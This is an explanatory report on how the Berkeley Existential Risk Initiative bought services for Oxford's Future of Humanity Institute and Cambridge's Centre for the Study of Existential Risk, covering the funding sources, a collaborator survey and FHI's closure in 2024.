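# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's support for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

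## Why did two British research centres need an American charity to buy things for them?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that buys goods and services for university research groups studying existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bernath was due to hand over to Elizabeth Cooper, the deputy director, on 15 November 2024 (*EA Organization Updates*, 2024). The central staff has always been tiny. In an application for funds, BERI (2017) listed a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors.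 Five years later, BERI was supporting 22 research groups and Bernath was looking for the first addition to the core team in three years (*BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, posted under the username sawyer, 2022).

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, and it closed in April 2024. Its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and it later focused mainly on existential risk, the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, and biological threats. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first few years, but around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It was always part of a university department, the Faculty of Philosophy. These details come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Sandberg (2024), one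 of FHI's researchers, who warns that the account is neither complete nor unbiased.

The University of Cambridge has a similar body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012 by the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, who later gave money to BERI as well. The founders announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, and Price soon approached FHI about applying for grants together, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director, and Sandberg calls the two centres "sibling institutes". CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists the centre's subjects as biological risks, the global environment, artificial intelligence and the management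 of extreme technological risks.

### Having money and being able to spend it

A university research group usually has no payroll or bank account of its own. Its donors give money to the university, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and pays the invoices under its own rules. So a group can be well funded and still have no quick way to hire a programmer for three weeks or reimburse a visitor's train fare.

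Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, funded BERI in July 2017 because it had the impression that universities often struggle to "flexibly spend funds" on technical or administrative support services (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2017). It gave no figures to support this. The grant was for work with a different group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy said only that it was plausible BERI could do the same for other institutions.

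The evidence for Oxford is better. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how much work it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. A much larger grant from 2018 stayed partly unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and to the hiring freezes that followed. The email count covers a single grant, perhaps the worst one, and comes from the side that lost the later dispute with the faculty. But the complaint is about a specific step that an outside buyer can skip.

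No comparable count has surfaced for CSER, so the case that Cambridge was equally slow rests on more general evidence. For example, the *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy*, by Tickell, the vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, for the UK government, concluded that unnecessary bureaucracy "diverts and hampers research" across the country.

FHI and CSER needed a buyer outside their universities that had money and an interest in their field. BERI happened to be one, but the buyer did not have to be an American charity.

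### How a collaboration works

BERI uses the word "collaboration" for a standing arrangement in which it buys things for a research group instead of giving the group a grant. In 2017, researchers approached BERI with a need, and the two sides discussed whether BERI could meet it. BERI later ran application rounds and started new groups on a trial basis. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, for example, began a trial in August 2020, and BERI planned to make it a "main" collaboration the next year, once a donor had given money for it, as *EA Organization Updates* (2021) reported.

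BERI decides whether to help. Under the 2017 rules, the executive director consulted advisers and vetted every task for its impact and its "replaceability", meaning roughly whether the help would have come from somewhere else anyway. BERI also planned to keep a private log of requests, with its reasons for accepting or refusing each one, and to show the log to funders in confidence.

If the answer is yes, BERI signs the contract or becomes the employer. It typically gave people small projects for a two-month trial before offering them larger ones. Someone BERI employs may spend the whole working week in a research group and have no part in running the charity. Cooper (2024) says in *BERI is Hiring* this was true of all BERI's employees and contractors outside the core team.

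BERI then pays, and the group owes nothing. The university never receives the money, and it has no contract to sign or invoice to process. Cooper reported spending 35% of a year as deputy director on direct support for the collaborations, which meant check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchases. Another 15% went on finance, including approving credit card spending. Over one fortnight Cooper logged 80 separate tasks, the shortest of which took a minute.

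With a grant, by contrast, the university takes in the donor's money, becomes the employer and applies its own hiring and purchasing rules, and the group has a budget that it can plan around. A group in a collaboration gives up some of that control, because it has to ask BERI each time and BERI can refuse. BERI told Open Philanthropy that it meant to be "quite flexible" in moving money between roles within the budget for any one collaboration. That suits a group whose needs change from month to month better than one that wants a five-year research post. A person on BERI's payroll is also not a member of the university's staff.

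### What BERI buys

BERI provides four kinds of help: assistants, contractors, events and flexible expenses. None of the published examples below mentions FHI or CSER. The detailed ones come from CHAI, and the rest are BERI's general descriptions of its work for collaborators.

Hiring assistants is the clearest example of why speed matters. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), mentions hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. The service has not changed much since. In 2026 BERI was advertising for a part-time executive research assistant to work with the Princeton Safe Robotics Laboratory.

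Contractors do skilled work that a group needs only occasionally. Sawyer lists software engineers, graphic designers, web developers and copy editors, and adds that BERI can pay people who live abroad. The 2017 application also gives a reason for using contractors that is unrelated to paperwork. A young academic builds a career on written research and gains little from tidying up a software package or reproducing someone else's result in usable form, but a programmer who hopes to work in industry can show that work to employers. On this view, the university lacked people with a reason to do the work, and hiring faster would not have changed that.

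One well-documented case of BERI's help with events is CHAI's first workshop, held in 2017 with 30 participants. CHAI was arranging it at short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's staff were not available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Gianna Kone, an administrator at the university, wrote afterwards that the coordinator was "able to be there when nobody else could be".

Most of the rest is flexible expenses, such as software subscriptions, equipment, food, an Uber account, or orders from suppliers the university does not deal with. In its 2023 call for applications, BERI described such things as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

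### One purchase by two routes

CHAI had both routes open at the same time for its website. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained the site. CHAI wanted to pay someone to take over and began hiring a contractor through the university. That process was still under way when BERI applied to Open Philanthropy in 2017.

BERI already had a web developer under contract and lent that person to CHAI in the meantime. CHAI staff emailed the developer when they wanted a change to the site, and it was usually made the same day. Milli, quoted by BERI, said that this was much faster than a student could manage and needed "almost no oversight". The testimonial is limited evidence because BERI collected it for a funding application. BERI also did not say when the university's hiring process ended, so nobody can work out how much time the loan saved. But the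 case does show BERI covering a job until the university could fill it, which is a more modest role than replacing the university's administration.

No public record traces a purchase by FHI or CSER through both its university and BERI, so this Oxford example is hypothetical. Suppose FHI had won a small grant to pay a copy editor. The funder approves the grant, then the university does, and then the faculty has to release the money into FHI's account, a step that once took 308 emails. Only then can FHI start hiring the editor. With BERI, a researcher at FHI writes to the charity and names the editor. BERI agrees, signs a contract with the editor and pays the bill from money it already holds.

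### When the two collaborations began

BERI's public statements give only approximate start dates for its support, which appears to have begun with FHI. In its 2017 application, BERI wrote that FHI had expressed interest and that a few small projects were in development. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's director of research, hoped that "we at Oxford might benefit" as BERI's capacity grew, which implies that little or nothing had happened yet.

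The earliest mention of a Cambridge group is from May 2020, when Bernath, posting as sawyer (2020), wrote in *BERI seeking new collaborators* that BERI had worked with university groups since 2017, including unnamed groups at Oxford and Cambridge. Two months later, *EA Organization Updates* (2020) listed FHI, CSER and CHAI as active collaborators, with six new trial groups joining them. FHI's collaboration therefore began between 2017 and the spring of 2020, and CSER's had probably begun by May 2020.

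BERI's own reports do not settle when the two collaborations began. The annual reports on its website start with 2020, when both were already running. There are activity updates for the earlier period, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on them up to the spring of 2018, has no entry for the start of either collaboration. That is weak evidence of a later start, since the timeline mostly records grants and could easily have omitted a few small purchases for Oxford.

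### Spending outside the university's view

BERI is quick because it is not bound by the university's controls, but some of those controls exist for good reasons. Hiring and purchasing rules make it harder to favour friends when awarding jobs and contracts, and an employer has to answer for how its staff treat one another. When BERI employs someone who works at one of the centres, the university may have no formal say in these matters. This concern follows from the design of the model. No known incident prompted it, and no published criticism of the FHI or CSER arrangements on these grounds has come to light.

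In October 2017, eight months after BERI was incorporated, Critch published a post on its blog about ethics and oversight as the organisation grew. The post referred to two earlier essays on "deserving trust", the idea that people whose work may have wide consequences should act in a way that merits the trust society has already placed in them, whether or not anyone is watching.

BERI's practical safeguards are those of an ordinary US charity. Its *Transparency* page links to a conflict-of-interest policy, a code of conduct that covers contractors as well as employees, and the annual Form 990, the public financial return that US charities file with the tax authority. People can complain about harassment to the executive director or, anonymously, to a professional mediator who does not work for BERI. The page also provides audited accounts for 2017 and for each year from 2020 to 2023. It lists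 nothing for 2018 and only a review, which is a lighter check than an audit, for 2019. The work with FHI and CSER was probably getting under way in those two years.

The code of conduct and the complaints route address part of the worry, because they apply to the people BERI places in a research group. The accounts and tax returns are published after the money is spent. None of the measures on the page gives a host university advance notice of a purchase or a hire, so a faculty at Oxford or Cambridge that wanted to know beforehand who would be working with its researchers, and on what terms, would have had to ask the researchers.

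## How much money was there, and who gave it?

The public record contains four gifts earmarked for the two collaborations, worth $552,000 in all, with $495,000 for FHI and $57,000 for CSER. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, was to give 97% of the total, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was to give the rest. These are recommended amounts, and how much BERI spent on each centre is not public.

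All four come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications, has a changing group of advisers assess them, and recommends to a few wealthy donors which grants to make. For each grant, SFF names a "receiving charity", the legal body that accepts a donation meant for a specific project.

| SFF round | Collaboration | Donor | Recommended | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
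| First half of 2020 | BERI-CSER | Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | BERI-FHI | Jaan Tallinn | $478,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | BERI-FHI | Jed McCaleb | $17,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | BERI-CSER | Jaan Tallinn | $37,000 | BERI |

SFF's list runs to 2026 but has no later entry for either collaboration. It does have later entries for other BERI collaborations, such as the one with CHAI, which had recommendations of $498,000 in the second half of 2021 and $631,000 in the first half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also included $59,200 for a "Newberry Bostrom Assistant Hire", recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with Tallinn as its largest donor. The BERI total excludes this amount because SFF had not yet named a receiving charity for it.

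The list is less reliable for 2019. It omits Tallinn's recommended gifts from the last round of that year, which appear only in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), but none of those were for either collaboration. For the previous round, the list includes only gifts from SFF's own money, so it could be missing a small early gift from Tallinn.

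### Two more sums linked to FHI

BERI was the receiving charity for two other FHI-linked sums in the first round of 2021. McCaleb was to give $17,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI. Tallinn was to give $253,000 for work on AI governance by two political scientists, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, "in collaboration with GovAI", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). SFF's main list describes the same sum as general support for GovAI.

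Counting both raises the FHI-linked money from $495,000 to $765,000, and the total for the two centres from $552,000 to $822,000. The smaller total better measures what FHI and CSER could draw on through BERI, because the extra $270,000 was for one team and two named academics. By the next round, GovAI had its own recommendation of $591,000, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as the receiving charity.

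### How SFF arrived at the figures

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In the 2021 round, six advisers, called Recommenders, each drew up a "marginal value function" for every application. This is a curve showing how much good the Recommender thought each further dollar would do. Tallinn and McCaleb drew similar curves for how far to defer to each Recommender. SFF's software simulated different ways of dividing the money. The Recommenders discussed and revised their estimates, and the donors could make final adjustments.

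The two donors' grants for the same project are therefore listed separately, and the project's total is their sum. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one of the six Recommenders was excited about, so a large figure does not mean that all six agreed. SFF did not publish how much BERI asked for in each case, and CSER may have needed less, so the figures of $478,000 and $37,000 do not show that FHI's collaboration was judged thirteen times as valuable as CSER's.

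SFF cautions that some listed grants "might not happen" if they prove difficult or slow to finalise, so the table could overstate what BERI received. It could also understate the amount, because any single Recommender could veto SFF's public endorsement of a grant. SFF would then leave the grant off that round's list, even if the donor chose to make it anyway.

### Did the money reach BERI?

Most of it probably did. Grantable, a company that compiles US charities' tax returns, lists a $20,000 payment from Founders Pledge Inc, an American charity, to BERI in 2020 for "general support of BERI/CSER collaboration". The amount, year and purpose all match Tallinn's recommended gift.

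The evidence for 2021 is less direct. Founders Pledge made BERI a payment or payments totalling $1,596,000, with six purposes listed together and no amount for each. They include FHI, CSER, and the work of Trager and Barnhart, which supports the announcement's description of the $253,000 over the main list's. The total is exactly the sum of six amounts that SFF recommended from Tallinn to BERI:

| Purpose in SFF's records | SFF round | Recommended from Tallinn |
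|---|---|---|
| BERI-FHI | First half of 2021 | $478,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | First half of 2021 | $333,000 |
| Trager and Barnhart | First half of 2021 | $253,000 |
| BERI-CHAI | Second half of 2021 | $248,000 |
| BERI's general support | Second half of 2020 | $247,000 |
| BERI-CSER | First half of 2021 | $37,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,596,000** |

Five of the six purposes match by name. The exception is the $247,000, which SFF called general support for BERI and the Founders Pledge return lists as a "machine learning research engineer program". The 2022 payment of $318,000 also equals the total of Tallinn's recommended gifts that year for BERI's collaborations with CHAI and with a group that SFF lists as ALL. In 2023, however, Founders Pledge paid $881,000 for three purposes for which SFF had recommended $1,250,000. Tallinn's name also does not appear in the purposes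 on these returns. Still, an exact match across six sums is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Tallinn's 2021 gifts for FHI and CSER very probably reached BERI in full.

McCaleb's two gifts of $17,000 cannot be traced in the same records. The next largest payer to BERI in 2021 was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $703,000 under the heading "Public Safety". Such foundations let individual donors direct gifts from accounts held by the foundation, and the tax return lists the foundation instead of the donor.

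### What BERI spent

BERI's Form 990s do not break down its spending by centre. In 2021, when most of the earmarked money seems to have arrived, BERI had revenue of $2,796,484 and expenses of $2,449,349, according to Grantable. It spent $3,434,694 the following year. Intellispect, another site that reproduces tax returns, quotes BERI's description of its work in 2022, which lists the University of Oxford and "several others" among its collaborators but does not name Cambridge.

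The 2024 return is more detailed. BERI reported spending $3,732,201 on its main university collaborations that year and named seven universities, including Oxford and Cambridge (Siviq). It also reported spending $171,223 on collaborations in Europe. This is the closest figure to a total for the British groups, but it is a poor estimate because it covers every European group and may leave out things BERI bought in America for a British one. FHI also closed in April of that year.

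BERI describes its annual reports, which cover 2020 to 2023, as "qualitative summaries" of its activities. Neither these reports nor the audited accounts appear to include a breakdown for FHI or CSER.

The money may also have sat unspent for some time. At the end of 2022, BERI held $5,075,587 that donors had restricted to particular purposes and $724,671 that it could use freely. The restricted funds could have included some of the FHI money, but the return does not list the purposes.

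### Money that went to the universities directly

SFF also recommended that these donors make some gifts without going through BERI, either straight to the two universities or to Cambridge in America, a US charity that takes donations for Cambridge.

| SFF round | Centre | Donor | Recommended | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | CSER | SFF | $40,000 | University of Cambridge |
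| Fourth quarter of 2019 | CSER | SFF | $50,000 | Cambridge in America |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | CSER | Jaan Tallinn | $20,000 | Cambridge in America |
| Second half of 2020 | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | SFF | $218,000 | University of Oxford |
| Second half of 2020 | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | Jaan Tallinn | $30,000 | University of Oxford |
| First half of 2021 | CSER | Jaan Tallinn | $145,000 | Cambridge in America |

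CSER's direct funding totals $255,000, more than four times what SFF recommended for it through BERI. FHI's totals $248,000, about half of what SFF recommended for it through BERI. BERI therefore supplemented CSER's ordinary university funding, at least among these donors, but was the larger channel for FHI.

The difference would make sense if money was harder to spend through Oxford than through Cambridge, and Oxford's freeze on FHI's fundraising may have widened it. The purpose of a gift also matters, since the $248,000 was for a programme that employed researchers, and a university is their natural employer. SFF gave no reasons for its choice of which charity received the money, either in 2021 or in its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020).

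FHI also had backers other than SFF's donors. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars, over six times the BERI-FHI total. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, which is a closer comparison. That money went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*. So within a year, BERI and Effective Ventures each handled roughly the same amount of support money for FHI, and BERI was not responsible for everything FHI bought outside the university.

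### BERI's general funds and its own grants

The totals above exclude BERI's general funding, although some of it must have helped the two centres indirectly by paying the staff who arranged their purchases. This funding included Tallinn's $247,000 and two grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. The first, in January 2020, was $150,000 to help BERI establish new collaborations, and the second was $100,000 for general support. Nobody has published a figure for how much of this money supported FHI or CSER.

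By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from SFF and about $5 million from others, according to the EA Forum's entry on BERI. These categories may overlap, because in the four SFF rounds that the entry cites, all the money for BERI came from Tallinn or McCaleb rather than from SFF's own funds. Either way, the $552,000 earmarked for FHI and CSER was a small part of what BERI raised.

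BERI also ran a grants programme for organisations, funded by Tallinn, until it handed that role to others in 2019. One of the programme's grants, of about $2 million, started SFF. Intellispect counts 18 grants by BERI from 2018 onwards, worth $5,923,837, but names only two recipients, neither of them a British centre. No grant from BERI to FHI or CSER is known, but the record is too incomplete to rule one out. Any such grant would be separate from the collaborations.

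### Tallinn's several roles

Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had "arguably done the most" of any technology investor to address the possible threat from AI. Tallinn was BERI's largest named donor and paid for the grant that started SFF. He then used SFF's advice to fund CSER, which he had co-founded, both directly and through BERI. The Founders Pledge payments in 2021, which appear to be Tallinn's money, made up 57% of all contributions to BERI that year.

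Critch also has overlapping roles, as chair of BERI's board and as someone who set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process. Critch was one of the Recommenders in late 2019, when SFF recommended the two gifts to CSER through Cambridge in America. In the 2021 round, SFF recommended $898,000 from Tallinn for Critch's own research at Berkeley. Four of that round's six Recommenders agreed to be named, and Critch was not one of them. The other two were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether they had ties to BERI or either centre.

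Tallinn was giving away personal wealth, and there is nothing improper about a founder supporting the centre they founded. The gifts through BERI do not suggest favouritism towards CSER either, since FHI, which Tallinn did not found, was due to receive over eight times as much. But the overlap does make the gifts weaker evidence. Because SFF has ties to BERI, its recommendation to fund a BERI collaboration should count for less than one from a funder with no history with either organisation.

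BERI has written safeguards, but the evidence for them is mostly its own statements. In its 2024 return, BERI stated that the people covered by its conflict-of-interest policy disclose their interests every year, that it monitors compliance, and that two of its three voting board members are independent (Siviq). It gave those answers three years after the main gifts. The rules in SFF's announcements for 2019, 2020 and 2021 let each Recommender veto endorsements, which could stop a grant that looked like a favour. The announcements contain no rule requiring a Recommender or donor with ties to an applicant to stand aside.

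## What did researchers say the help achieved?

Researchers at FHI and CSER have said very little in public about what BERI's help achieved. One academic paper with links to Oxford credits BERI with unspecified support, and no similar credit from CSER has been found. The fullest evidence is an anonymous survey from January 2022, in which people from across BERI's collaborations rated its help highly, but the survey has no separate results for either centre.

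### A paper with links to Oxford

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, thanks BERI and a Georgetown University research centre for "research support" but does not explain what BERI supplied. The acknowledgements also name four research assistants. BERI hires assistants, so it may have employed one or more of them. The paper lists its funders separately and does not include BERI, which fits BERI's practice of providing help instead of grants.

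The paper's connection to FHI is plausible but indirect. Open Philanthropy helped fund the project through a grant for Oxford research on the "Global Politics of AI", a subject close to that of FHI's GovAI team. But the project also had ties to the University of Pennsylvania, whose ethics board exempted it from review, and GovAI had left FHI by the time the paper came out in June 2022. The acknowledgements credit BERI but do not name the collaboration through which it helped, and BERI was working with many other groups by then, so the paper is only a possible result of the FHI collaboration.

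The 2017 application by BERI adds nothing to the list, since it named no finished piece of work for FHI.

Researchers may well have credited BERI elsewhere. Funders often require researchers to acknowledge grants, but researchers aren't expected to mention who paid for copy editing or train tickets, so BERI's smaller jobs could easily go unmentioned in publications. BERI's annual reports are the most likely place to find more examples, though these would be BERI's own descriptions of its work unless the reports quoted the researchers.

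### CSER's own reports

CSER's reports from 2018 to 2020 do not mention BERI where they cover staff, visitors and events, although they do mention fairly small contributions from others. For example, CSER (2018) noted that the curator of a planned art exhibition had secured help in kind from another Cambridge research centre and money from a local business district. The following spring, CSER (2019) named the business school centre that was sharing the cost of one researcher's post. BERI's absence from these two reports means little, though, because its collaboration with CSER may not have started by then.

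The reports from 2020 are more informative because they cover the period when the collaboration was starting or under way. In February, CSER (2020) described several needs of the kind BERI meets. CSER had just hired a part-time research assistant for Martin Rees, but as part of a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It also wanted more administrative support "as soon as we are able".

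The same report lists what four visiting researchers had produced the previous summer. For instance, one wrote a report on lethal autonomous weapons with a CSER researcher, and another contributed to a colleague's database. CSER was evidently willing to attribute specific results to temporary helpers, but it did not say who had paid for the visits, so there is no basis for crediting BERI with them.

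CSER (2020) counted seven peer-reviewed papers and two reports among its highlights for the first half of 2020, again without mentioning BERI. Individual papers might still thank BERI in their acknowledgements, but the authors' posts at CSER are not evidence that BERI helped them. The pandemic may also have reduced what BERI could usefully do. By September, CSER's team was working remotely and planned to hold its November conference online, so it needed less help with travel and venues (CSER, 2020).

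### What a research assistant cost

A 2021 grant gives a rough idea of what such help cost at CSER. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, lists $6,917 in its report *May 2021* (2021) for a research assistant to Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. The two CSER researchers wanted to use the lessons of COVID-19 to improve the prevention of other global catastrophes.

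The entry does not mention BERI, although elsewhere in the report the fund describes a $60,000 grant to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as support "via" BERI. The omission is not conclusive, because the report also lists $48,000 for research engineers at CHAI, one of BERI's closest collaborators, without saying who would employ them. But there is no evidence that BERI had any part in the CSER grant, so the grant does not belong among BERI's achievements.

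The entry gives no hours or rate of pay. If other assistants cost about the same, the $37,000 SFF recommended for the CSER collaboration in 2021 would have paid for five.

Whether an assistant is worth $6,917 depends on how much of the researchers' time the assistant frees. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, gave a rule of thumb for valuing researchers' time when explaining a different grant in the same report. Gleave would be very excited to pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, would weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against $200. At $100 an hour, the assistant would have had to free a combined total of about 69 hours for Whittlestone and Avin. Gleave stressed that the right price could be four times higher or lower depending on the person.

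### The January 2022 survey

BERI sent its survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. It favoured people it had helped recently, including 47 in 2021, and added some it had worked with especially closely before then. Twenty-eight people replied, all anonymously. BERI asked them to estimate what percentage of their own projects fitted each of three descriptions.

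| Description of the project | Average answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% | 28 |
| Would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% | 28 |
| BERI's involvement made it slower or more difficult | 1% | 23 |

By these estimates, BERI more often saved researchers time and effort than made a project possible. The first two averages total 89%, so about 11% of projects would presumably have gone much the same way without BERI.

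BERI gave each respondent equal weight when it calculated the averages. It acknowledged in a footnote that this treats all its collaborators as having the same number of projects, which they did not. For example, one researcher might have a single project that would not have happened without BERI, and another might have nine that would all have happened anyway. Their answers of 100% and 0% would average 50%, although BERI had made only one project in ten possible. The survey's 35% is therefore the average of the researchers' estimates, and the share of all BERI's projects that depended on its help could be higher or lower.

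The 1% figure comes from one person's answer. Of the 23 people who answered the question about harm, 22 said BERI had not made any of their projects slower or more difficult, and one said it had done so for 20% of them. Dividing 20 by 23 gives 0.87%, which BERI rounded up. If the five people who skipped the question had also said 20%, the average would have been only about 4%.

### How far to trust the answers

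The response rate was 48%, and the 30 people who did not reply could have had quite different experiences. The average for the first question would fall from 35% to 17% if they had all said that none of their projects depended on BERI, and rise to 69% if they had all said that every project did. The more general finding is more robust, because even if BERI had made no difference to any of their projects, the average share that it had made either possible or easier would be 43% across all 58 people.

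BERI's choice of whom to survey probably made the results more favourable. It asked people it had helped in the past year, who could remember the details, but this made the survey less likely to reach anyone who had tried BERI, found it disappointing and stopped asking for help. The questions also covered only projects in which BERI had been involved, so they could not measure how much its refusals had hindered researchers.

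Respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A researcher who turned to BERI because the university was slow may never have found out whether the university would have approved the request or another charity would have helped. BERI's published summary also does not define "project", so one respondent might have meant a whole research programme and another a single workshop. A project that would not have happened without BERI was also not necessarily important.

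BERI surveyed people who received its free help. The survey was anonymous, which made it easier to complain, but respondents who wanted the help to continue still had a reason to answer generously, because good results could help BERI raise money. BERI also chose the recipients, wrote the questions and edited the comments for publication. To its credit, it asked directly about harm, published the one unfavourable answer and explained the weakness in its averages.

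The main difficulty for FHI and CSER is that BERI did not break the results down by research group. If both were among the 14 collaborations, at least one person from each received the survey, but there is no way to tell whether any of them replied. The averages cover BERI's collaborators in general, so FHI or CSER could have been well above or below them.

### What people liked and disliked

BERI published ten comments about what people liked. Most people praised its speed, its flexibility or a particular staff member's helpfulness. One person described "help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another valued how little administrative time BERI required and its willingness to support experiments. These comments fit the finding that BERI mostly saved people time.

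One respondent doubted that they could have set up an organisation without BERI, which had helped with "some tricky operations issues". This is the most substantial achievement in the comments, but BERI removed the organisation's name to protect the respondent's anonymity, so it is unclear whether the organisation was connected with either British centre.

Only four comments appeared under dislikes. One person could not think of anything, and another wished there were more of BERI. A third said that BERI's advice was "generally 90% good but sometimes not", and that following their own intuition would sometimes have been better. BERI removed the respondent's example, so readers cannot judge how serious the bad advice was. BERI also left out one whole comment because it could not anonymise it, and did not say whether that comment was favourable.

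The remaining complaint came from a respondent who left an organisation, no longer qualified for BERI's operational support, and had to move the work to a different provider. They would have liked to stay with BERI, or at least to keep its help for longer.

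## How did the arrangements end?

BERI has published no end date for either collaboration. The one with FHI must have ended by 16 April 2024, when the institute closed, but the last dated records that name FHI as a collaborator are from 2021. CSER is still open, and BERI may still be helping it.

### FHI under the freeze

According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In his November 2024 history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions.

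The fundraising freeze probably did less damage at first, because FHI still had much of the £13.3 million Open Philanthropy had given it in 2018. The hiring freeze was more serious, because FHI had to keep recruiting to maintain its size. It gave its researchers contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough.

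GovAI left FHI in 2021. *July 2021*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, attributes the move to GovAI's head, Allan Dafoe, taking a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, which meant he could no longer lead a centre inside the university. GovAI asked for $257,000 to set itself up as a nonprofit, including legal costs and the salaries of its first two employees. The fund paid $177,000 and another funder paid the rest. Some AI governance researchers stayed at FHI and were forming a group under Ben Garfinkel, who also co-led the nonprofit. The report does not mention the freeze, although a nonprofit could hire without asking the faculty.

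FHI's management was also under strain. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for research scholars, resigned in August 2021, writing in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put personal research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Tanya Singh, a senior operations staff member, left in June 2022. The faculty lent FHI an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

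In January 2023, the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a 1996 email containing racist remarks and his newly published apology for it. The university concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. He could not contact colleagues during the suspension, and the university reportedly refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone except Bostrom, its director.

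Senior staff at FHI considered bringing in a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded. In late 2023, the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for Hammond's computer back.

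### FHI's explanation and Oxford's

Oxford gave almost no reasons in its public statement. It said that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided, after such a review, to close FHI. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" and did not mention the freeze. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI and had said that the email played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

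In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work.

In his more self-critical final report, Sandberg wrote that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in an online discussion of the report, where he said he expected that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with the faculty was the largest single cause. He based this on four years of dealing with the faculty while at FHI, but that was well before the freeze.

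The two sides therefore agree that administration was the problem, but differ on whether the faculty was responding to an institute it could not manage or trying to get rid of one it disliked. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable but more conventional research group, had survived in the same faculty, so bureaucracy alone does not explain what happened to FHI. Neither the faculty nor the university has published its reasons for the freeze, and the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed.

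### What outside help could get round

The terms of the freeze are not public either, so it is unclear whether the ban on fundraising covered gifts to an outside charity for FHI's benefit. Other outside help did continue. Bergal and colleagues list $28,320 for James Bernardi to spend eight months on AI safety research with a doctoral student at FHI. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2022) reported that it shared offices with FHI, gave it advice and had at times given it grants.

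BERI could pay an assistant or a contractor outside the university's staff, but it could not appoint a university researcher or renew one's contract, which was what FHI most needed. As people left FHI, there were fewer researchers for an assistant to help and fewer administrators to arrange that help. The university's rules also applied at Trajan House, the office FHI shared with effective altruism charities, where FHI's staff could not use the nap room because they were university employees.

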